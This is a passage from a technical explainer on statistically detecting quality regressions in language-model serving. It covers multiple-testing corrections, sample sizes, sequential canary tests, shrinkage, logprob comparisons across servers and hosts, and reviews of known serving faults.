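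The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank i with a limit of i/m × 5%. It finds the last p-value that is at or below its limit, then flags that slice and every slice ranked before it. This invented example has ten slices, so the limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and so on.

| Rank | Slice | p-value | Limit | Bonferroni (0.005) | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
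| 1 | Chip type B | 0.001 | 0.005 | Flagged | Flagged |
| 2 | Prompts over 200,000 tokens | 0.008 | 0.010 | | Flagged |
| 3 | Lithuanian | 0.017 | 0.015 | | Flagged |
| 4 | Resumed sessions | 0.019 | 0.020 | | Flagged |
| 5 | Free accounts | 0.060 | 0.025 | | |
| 6 to 10 | Five others | 0.210 or more | 0.030 to 0.050 | | |

Lithuanian misses its own limit, but the procedure flags it because resumed sessions, one rank lower, are within theirs.

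The choice of correction for multiple comparisons can change an important conclusion. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed a trial of two heart attack treatments that had made 15 comparisons. With the Bonferroni correction, three results were significant, all concerning allergic reactions and bleeding. With their own procedure, the reduction in deaths was also significant, because its p-value of 0.0095 was below the limit of 0.0133.

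The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure often gains little over Bonferroni when a regression is confined to a few slices. Both compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, where m is the number of slices tested, so if one slice in 1,000 is broken, that slice needs about as much data under either method. The advantage grows with the number of affected slices. Overlapping slices can increase that number, since a fault on chip type B also raises the failure rate of "chip type B in Europe" and many similar slices. But if one fault puts 95 overlapping slices on the list, the procedure tolerates about five false alarms alongside them, and those five will look like separate problems.

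Both methods work only if engineers count every slice they looked at, including those they dismissed after glancing at a chart. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies either the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure or a refinement of Bonferroni to all the comparisons, so a user can't correct only for the ones that seem worth reporting.

Testing in two stages also takes fewer items when engineers have to run every test item specially. They could test all 1,000 slices at the 5% significance level, then retest the 50 or so flagged slices on fresh items, correcting for the number retested. With 90% power at each stage, or about 80% overall, this takes about 640,000 items per version, compared with 1.3 million for a single corrected test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used a similar staged design to look for biases that models don't mention, with 766 to 2,500 pairs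 of inputs for each candidate at the last stage. It reported 52 biases of 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. For 17 of them, the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data) included zero.

### Why a 1,000-item test set falls short

If a test set of 1,000 items mirrors traffic, 10 of them come from the 1% slice. On average, the old version would fail 0.5 of those 10 items and the new version would fail 1.

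Ten items are too few to show a regression in one slice if engineers test 1,000 slices and apply a Bonferroni correction, even if the old version got all ten right and the new one got all ten wrong. If flips in either direction were equally likely, the probability of all ten going in the same direction would be 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.002. That is convincing for a single slice chosen beforehand, but it is about 40 times the Bonferroni limit of 0.00005 for 1,000 slices.

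Pairing the two versions' answers to each item makes a test set go further. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula:

n = (zα + zβ)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K₁ + σ₂²/K₂) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and ω² measures how much the difference between the versions varies from question to question. The terms σ₁² and σ₂² measure how much each version's result varies when it answers the same question again, and K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of attempts. Miller, of Anthropic, calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions in an example without any variation between attempts, and advises that new tests have at least 1,000. (The example uses 1/9 for ω², but its assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the answer to about 730. The advice is still reasonable, because real answers do vary between attempts.)

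Pairing and repetition together can greatly reduce the difference needed for significance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, Meta, 2025) gives an example using HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, and a model that solves half of them. If the two models being compared answered different problems, their scores would have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over repeated attempts reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. (For 80% power, the true difference has to be about 1.4 times these figures.) Wang also found that on most tests the variation between attempts was larger than the variation between questions, so repeated attempts are often worth running.

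But repeated attempts can't remove the variation between questions. Under Miller's assumptions, with ω² at 1/12, the smallest loss detectable with ten items from a slice is about 26 points, however many times the models answer them. Repetition would give a precise measure of the new version's performance on those ten questions but little information about the rest of the slice.

Setting the temperature to 0 makes the answers more repeatable, but it doesn't solve the problem either. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across questions. At temperature 0, the model gets each question always right or always wrong, so the variance between questions triples.

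### Errors that more data does not reduce

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. A test meant to raise false alarms 5% of the time raises them 24% of the time if the standard error is 40% too small, and 43% of the time if it is 60% too small.

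Messing's paper, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), traces the problem to choices that most evaluations make once, such as the wording of the prompt and the model that grades the answers. Another reasonable choice would have given a different score. If τ is the typical size of that difference, the standard error of a failure rate p is

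√(p(1 − p)/n + τ²),

and only the first part shrinks as n grows. Suppose p is 5% and τ is 1 percentage point. With 430 requests, the first part alone gives an error of 1.05 points, and the true figure is 1.45. With 43,000 requests, the first part falls to about 0.1 points but the true figure is still 1.0, so a naive calculation understates the error by a factor of ten. Simulations in the paper show the same pattern, with naive confidence intervals becoming less reliable as the number of items increases.

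As with replayed prompts, much of this error cancels when both versions get the same prompts and grader, unless the update changes the style of the replies and the grader is biased for or against the new style.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a check that compares two samples from the same model, like Google's A/A tests. It also uses equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference larger than a set size. A provider needs this kind of test to declare a slice healthy, since finding no significant difference may only mean that the slice was small.

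### Requests from the same user

The sample-size formula treats every request as independent, but one person's requests tend to succeed or fail together. They may concern the same difficult project, or sticky routing may keep sending them to the same server. If each user sends m requests, and the correlation between the results of two requests from the same user is ρ, the number of requests needed rises by a factor of

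1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The factor is 1 when results from the same user are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and rises to m, the number of requests per user, when they are all the same (ρ = 1). In that case, more requests from the same user add no information. With 20 requests per user and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the test needs about 2,900 requests from 145 users instead of 430 requests.

Judging by test data, a correlation of 0.3 is plausible. For a set of mathematics problems, each translated into ten languages, Miller's standard errors were 1.88 times as large when he accounted for the correlation between translations of the same problem, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, so a test would need about nine times as many questions as the naive formula suggests.

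Engineers can measure the correlation from the results with Miller's method, which statisticians call clustered standard errors, provided that the log shows which requests came from the same user. They can also calculate one figure per user and compare users. A fault can itself increase the correlation. If a bad server handles all of one user's requests and none of another's, an estimate from healthy traffic will be too low.

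### Checking the results every few minutes

All these formulas assume that engineers choose n in advance and test once. During a release they want to check often, because a bad change keeps doing harm until someone stops it, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. A team that tests growing data at the 5% significance level five times, at equal intervals, raises a false alarm about 14% of the time, and with ten checks about 19% of the time.

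Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe this problem at Netflix, where developers repeatedly checked canary releases with tests designed to be used only once. They simulated 100 canary tests in which the two versions were identical and checked the results after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 runs. A sequential test, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a set level no matter how often developers check the results, raised none.

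A sequential test pays for this with a wider margin of error. When a test estimates a share from n observations and accepts a false-alarm rate α, the margins that Lindon and colleagues compare are

single use: √(ln(2/α) / 2n)

any number of looks: 0.85 × √((ln ln(en) + 0.8 × ln(1612/α)) / n),

where ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. With 10,000 observations and α = 5%, the margins are 1.4 and 2.8 percentage points. Halving a margin takes four times as much data, so the freedom to look at any time roughly quadruples the data needed for the same precision.

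That is not a problem for Netflix. In one canary release, the new app took longer to start a film after the user pressed play, and the sequential test detected this in about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped films from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected it in 11 seconds. The company's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more. The sequential test also compares the whole range of delays, so it can detect a change that lengthens only the longest delays without changing the average.

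Those speeds depend on a very high rate of events. Lindon and colleagues note that the test takes longer on a rarely used device, and the same is true of a small slice. A margin that works for any kind of measurement also requires more data than necessary when failures are rare. By their formula, separating a 10% failure rate from a 5% one would take about 13,000 requests per version, 30 times the single-use figure of 430. A sequential test designed for counting failures should need far fewer.

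*Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) shortens canary tests on Netflix data by using other recorded information to explain part of the variation. It uses the device rather than the individual playback as the unit of the experiment, which accounts for correlation among results from the same device.

### Pulling small slices towards the average

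Failure rates for small slices jump around. Of 1,000 healthy slices with 100 requests each and a true failure rate of 5%, about four will show 12% or more by chance. Shrinkage steadies such estimates by pulling each one towards the overall rate:

estimate = overall rate + B × (slice's observed rate − overall rate), with B = τ² / (τ² + p(1 − p)/n).

In this formula, τ is how much the slices' true rates typically differ. B is close to 1 for a large slice, so its estimate stays near its observed rate, and close to 0 for a tiny one. If τ is 1 percentage point, a slice with 100 requests has B = 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.000475), or 0.17. An observed rate of 12% then becomes 6.2%, which no longer triggers a false alarm.

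Shrinkage can also hide a real fault. If the slice's failure rate has truly doubled to 10%, its estimate will average 5.9% after 100 requests, which looks healthy. After 1,320 requests, B is 0.73 and the estimate averages 8.7%, so the problem arises mainly when data are scarce, as they are early in a release.

Medical statisticians know this trade-off from drug trials. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence from identical large trials that shrunk estimates can predict results more accurately than raw ones. According to *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024), the bias is likely to be largest in subgroups whose true effect differs from the rest.

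Similar methods exist for testing machine-learning models. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) notes that analysts often drop very small groups or merge them into an "other" category, and reports reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations. This helps anyone who wants a fair table of results, but these methods aim to be accurate across groups as a whole. *SureMap* (2024), for example, evaluates its estimates by their average error over all groups, partly because outliers affect this measure less. Someone searching for a confined regression is looking for the outlier, so it is safer to publish the shrunk figures and base alarms on the raw ones, with a correction for the number of slices.

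### A canary release, worked through

Suppose a provider with a million requests a day sends 1% of them to a new version and another 1% to a control group on the old version. The new version handles 10,000 requests a day, of which about 100 come from the slice that makes up 1% of traffic. Collecting 430 requests from that slice takes 4.3 days, even if engineers know which slice to watch, every request is independent and nobody looks at the results early.

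| What the engineers allow for | Requests needed in the slice, per version | Duration of the canary |
|---|---|---|
| One known slice, independent requests | 430 | 4.3 days |
| A search of 1,000 slices | 1,320 | 13 days |
| 20 requests per user, correlation 0.3 | 2,900 | 29 days |
| Both | 8,800 | 88 days |

The last two rows are optimistic because they are calculated as if new users keep arriving, whereas a canary usually keeps the same accounts throughout. The slice's 100 daily requests might come from five people who send 20 each. If the same five return every day, each new request adds less information than the one before. With a correlation of 0.3 between requests from the same person, the test can never provide more information than about 17 independent requests (5 / 0.3), however long it runs.

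Using all the remaining traffic as the control group, instead of an equal 1%, cuts the requests needed from the canary to about 280, or 2.8 days. A fair comparison is then harder, because the two groups need the same mix of machines and users. Engineers who are worried about a few specific slices can also send the new version 10% of the requests from those slices and 1% of everything else, which gives them 1,000 requests a day from each slice.

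A larger canary detects a regression sooner and, for a slice of this kind, may do no more harm before detection. Each request in the slice has an extra 5% chance of failing, so the 430 requests needed for detection produce about 22 extra failures, whether they arrive over four days in a 1% canary or in about two hours with half of all traffic on the new version. The smaller canary limits the harm done while engineers react. If they take a day to notice the alarm and reverse the change, the larger release produces another 250 failures in the slice and the 1% canary another five.

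## Testing every server configuration with the same prompts

A 1% canary needs more than four days to collect 430 requests from a small slice. Engineers don't have to wait for users to run into a fault if it lies in the provider's own servers. A provider can't list every kind of user, but it knows which chips, compiled programs and settings it runs, so it can send the same prompts to each configuration at the same moment and compare the replies. OpenAI did something similar in October 2025, when it ran evaluations on every type of hardware behind Codex.

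Every server gets the same prompts, so a difference between them can't come from a shift in traffic or an update that reaches all of them at once. This means the comparison also misses any fault that all the servers share, so engineers should compare each server with results saved before the update as well. Fixed prompts also contain no private data. Anthropic said its privacy controls, which limit engineers' access to conversations with Claude, made its 2025 faults harder to investigate.

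### Why probabilities show more than scores

Suppose a fault on one configuration lowers the probability of the right answer to a question from 95% to 93%. If engineers only mark answers right or wrong, they need about 2,200 answers from each configuration to detect the drop, according to the sample-size formula. At temperature 0, no number of answers would be enough, because both configurations would give the right answer every time.

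Engineers who can read the probability itself need far fewer requests. If the readings vary by about one percentage point between requests, ten requests to each configuration give the difference between their averages a standard error of 0.45 points, so a 2-point drop is easy to detect.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test on this idea. It sends the one-letter prompt "x" several times to each of two servers, asks for a single token, and records the logprobs (natural logarithms of the probabilities) of the likeliest tokens. It then calculates

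distance = average over tokens of |mean logprob on server A − mean logprob on server B|.

Here is an invented example with three tokens.

| Token | Probability on A | Probability on B | Logprob on A | Logprob on B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.357 | −0.431 | 0.074 |
| no | 0.20 | 0.24 | −1.609 | −1.427 | 0.182 |
| maybe | 0.10 | 0.11 | −2.303 | −2.207 | 0.095 |

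The distance is the average of the last column, 0.117. Both servers would answer "yes" at temperature 0, so a test score would show no difference.

To see how small a change the test could detect, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models by training them further, deleting weights or adding random noise. Their test distinguished altered models from originals with an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for scores on 100 algebra questions, a gap within the margin of error. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check costs $0.14 a year with logprobs and $332 with the algebra questions. Logprobs were also better at detecting the subtlest changes. They reliably revealed the deletion of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra scores reliably revealed deletions only when about one weight in 16 was removed.

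Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, return logprobs to customers. A provider can read logprobs on its own servers even if it doesn't return them to customers.

### Setting a threshold

Because of rounding, two healthy servers almost never return identical logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues allow for this with a permutation test. They pool the logprobs from both servers, split them at random into two groups many times, and calculate the distance between the groups each time. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give a distance at least as large as the one between the two servers, the p-value is 0.003.

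That works for two servers of the same type. GPUs and TPUs round differently even when both are working correctly, so with enough requests a permutation test will flag every GPU and TPU pair. Engineers should instead measure the distances between configurations they believe are sound and set the threshold above them. If 200 such comparisons gave distances of 0.01 to 0.06, a threshold of 0.08 would flag the pair in the table. However, if one chip type already has a fault when these distances are measured, this method will treat the fault's effects as normal.

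Frequent checks also need a strict threshold. With 20 configurations, hourly checks and a 1% false-alarm rate per check, engineers would get about five false alarms a day. If they acted only when the same configuration failed twice in a row, they would get one about every three weeks, assuming chance errors in successive hours are independent.

Because a different reply isn't always a worse one, Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their check to decide when to run more thorough tests.

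### Companies that host the same open model

Most published comparisons come from outsiders testing companies that host the same open model. The companies start from the same weights but use their own chips, software and settings, so comparing them is similar to comparing a single provider's configurations.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 such services from nine companies in the summer of 2024. The services ran four of Meta's Llama models. In the main test, each service continued 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, about ten times each, at temperature 1. Gao and colleagues also generated continuations from Meta's published weights, then counted the positions at which two continuations had the same character. If continuations from the same source match each other more often than they match those from the other source, the two sources are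 probably not running the same model in the same way.

To allow for harmless differences, Gao and colleagues accepted two versions of the reference, one in fp32 and one in a 16-bit format, and failed a service only if it differed from both. Even so, 11 of the 31 services (35%) failed, including all of Perplexity's. Its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed that they made changes that could affect replies. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses his role and says that none of the companies saw the results before publication.

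A failure in this test doesn't prove that a service is worse. On a coding test, the distance between two sources explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the same method to unofficial resellers of commercial models, warns that a pass covers only the prompts in the test. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work concluding that software tests cannot reliably detect subtle substitutions by a host that tries to hide them. A provider checking its own servers doesn't face that problem.

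Later work has focused on lowering the cost of the check so that testers can repeat it. Chauvin and colleagues sent their one-letter prompt every hour to 189 services from ten companies for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models, and none in OpenAI's 19 services. They counted a change only if the distance was above 1.0, meaning the probabilities had moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so they may have missed many smaller changes. Nobody outside the companies knows what the changes were. Of the companies they asked, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

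In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect model changes in services that hide their logprobs. They use prompts on which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied, so that even at temperature 0 the service sometimes answers with one and sometimes with the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the service then gives the same answer every time. With five such prompts, hourly checks cost $2.20 a year and reached an AUC of 0.9 on deliberately altered models. In daily checks of 53 services over 23 days, the team found 8 lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

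Near-ties are a poor way to compare chip types, because ordinary rounding can break them too. They are also specific to one model, so engineers may have to find new ones after every update. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead proposes using one set of ordinary prompts for all models, with a sequential test like Netflix's.

### Moonshot's tests of companies that host Kimi

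Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, publishes their weights so other companies can host them. After complaints that Kimi K2 made faulty tool calls, Moonshot began sending the same 4,000 requests to each host and to its own API. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports two measures. Trigger similarity is an F1 score for how well a host's model matches the official one in deciding when to call a tool. Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls that have the right format. These are some of the results from November 15, 2025.

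| Host | K2 Thinking: trigger similarity | K2 Thinking: schema accuracy | K2 0905: trigger similarity | K2 0905: schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 73% or more | 100% | 80% or more | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 73% or more | 86.9% | 80% or more | 100% |
| Together | 73% or more | 84.6% | 80% or more | 72.0% |
| NovitaAI | 72.2% | 96.5% | 80% or more | 100% |
| Chutes | 68.1% | 83.1% | 80% or more | 96.7% |
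| Groq | Not listed | Not listed | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | Not listed | Not listed | 50.6% | 84.5% |

DeepInfra did well on one model and badly on another, so a provider can't assume that a configuration is sound because an earlier model ran well on it. Groq's tool calls all had the right format, but its model often called tools when the official one didn't, or failed to call them when the official one did.

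Moonshot chose the cut-offs of 73% and 80% by running its own API several times. For K2 Thinking, the average similarity was only 76%, because at temperature 1 even the official model doesn't always make the same choice twice. But the official API's score hardly varied between runs, and the lowest was 75.81%. A host could therefore pass the 73% cut-off and still be slightly worse than the original.

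Four hosts of K2 0905 (Together, AtlasCloud, Baseten and Volc) had schema accuracies of about 72%, within one point of each other. SGLang, the open-source serving program, scored 73% when Moonshot tested it. The hosts may well have been running similar software with the same gap.

A developer investigated that kind of gap in another open-source serving program, and vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what he found. In his first run on the same 4,000 requests, K2 0905 made 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's API. He traced the failures to three faults:

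- For security, vLLM passed on only the options that the model's prompt-building code explicitly declared. This dropped the option that adds a marker for the start of the model's turn, so the model often continued the user's text instead of replying.
- When an earlier message in the conversation was empty, vLLM turned it into a list, and the prompt-building code inserted the list's raw text into the prompt.
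- If the history contained tool calls labelled in another system's style, the model sometimes copied that style, and vLLM then discarded the call because it couldn't read the label.

After fixes, the count rose to about 1,000. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that weren't listed in the request. Moonshot's own API prevents these by restricting which tokens the model can choose.

All three faults were in the software around the model, not in its weights or arithmetic. Two of them depended on what was already in the conversation, so a test of single short questions would have missed them. A test that sent finished prompts straight to the model would have missed all three, because it would have bypassed that software.

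Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with Kimi K2.6, widens the test to six checks. They cover sampling settings, text in images, image preprocessing, tool calls, a full coding task, and long mathematical answers. The long answers can reveal faults in stored results that short answers hide. Moonshot found that wrong sampling settings explained a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported. All six checks take about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. A provider with 20 configurations would need more than 12 days to run them one after another, so tests like these make more sense before a release, or after a quicker check finds a possible problem, than every hour.

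### Covering combinations of settings

Ten settings with five values each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, configurations. At ten seconds each, testing them all would take about three years. Combinatorial coverage needs fewer tests because it requires only that every pair of values appear together in at least one test. There are 1,125 such pairs and each test covers 45, so covering them all takes at least 25 tests.

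Covering every pair of values for ten settings with five values each takes more than 25 tests. In a set of 25, each pair of values from two different settings could appear only once, so no two tests could share more than one value. Each value would appear in five tests, which form 10 pairs of tests. Each setting would therefore use up 5 × 10 = 50 of the 300 possible pairs, leaving room for only six settings. For ten settings, the usual programs for building such sets need perhaps 40 to 50 tests.

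Whether testing pairs of conditions is enough depends on how many conditions it takes to trigger a real fault. Researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, studied failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. Most of the failures were triggered by only one or two conditions, and none took more than six.

The hardest faults to find in language models may be those that depend on several settings at once, because ordinary testing removes the simpler ones. The approximate top-k fault depended on at least the chip type, model and batch size. A set of 45 tests that covers every pair of values has about a 30% chance of including a given combination of three. Covering all 15,000 combinations of three would take at least 125 tests.

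Many combinations are impossible. For example, a TPU can't run NVIDIA's software. A provider with 40 real serving paths should test all 40. Combinatorial coverage is more useful for factors that vary between requests on the same server, such as batch size, prompt length, output format, reasoning effort and the number of tools.

### Faults that fixed prompts miss

A test can run on the right server and still miss a fault. The approximate top-k fault depended on batch size and on neighbouring operations, so a prompt sent to an idle server might never have triggered it. Chauvin and colleagues made their laboratory tests more realistic by mixing 16 test prompts with 48 taken from real conversations. Engineers can vary the batch size in the same way, but they can't list every operation that might run before the faulty one.

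Comparing probabilities might not have revealed that fault anyway. The server dropped the best token while selecting candidates, after the model had calculated its probabilities, so logprobs recorded before that step would have looked normal. Engineers therefore need to compare the chosen tokens as well. If the fault dropped one token in a thousand, they would need to compare about 3,000 tokens for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

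Test requests also may not take the same route as real ones. Prompts sent directly to each server bypass the load balancer, so they can't show whether it is sending requests to the wrong pool. Prompts sent through the load balancer can still miss a rare routing error. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, 100 randomly routed test requests would have had a 45% chance of all reaching the right servers. Some routers also use the opening of the prompt to choose a machine, so a fixed prompt may keep returning to the same one. Engineers can avoid this by changing the first few words each time, but then the prompts are no longer identical.

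Testing every configuration becomes expensive when the prompts are long. At Opus 4.7's launch price, sending ten 500,000-token requests to each of 20 configurations costs $500, or about $180,000 a year if engineers do it daily. The same round with the prompt "x" costs less than a cent.

### Anthropic's changes after 2025

Anthropic also planned tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy. It did not say how many configurations its continuous tests on production servers would cover, or how large a drop would raise an alarm.

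The table gives a rough judgement of whether tests like these would have caught the three faults of 2025 and the three changes that harmed Claude Code in 2026.

| Fault | Caught? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error, 2025 | Probably | Short prompts sent to the long-context servers would have got worse replies |
| Thai and Chinese characters, 2025 | Probably | The character test looks for exactly this, if the test prompts happen to trigger it |
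| Approximate top-k, 2025 | Perhaps | The tests would have needed the right model and batch size |
| Lower default effort, 2026 | No | The product requested less effort, and every server did as it was told |
| Idle-session bug, 2026 | No | It needed an hour's pause in a Claude Code session |
| Length limit, 2026 | Only with broad enough evaluations | Every server received the same instruction, and several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss |

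The 2026 changes don't show that the new tests failed, because the servers were working properly. To catch those changes, Anthropic would have had to test the product as well as the servers, by running the public build of Claude Code with its default settings through a scripted working day that includes an idle period, such as a lunch break.
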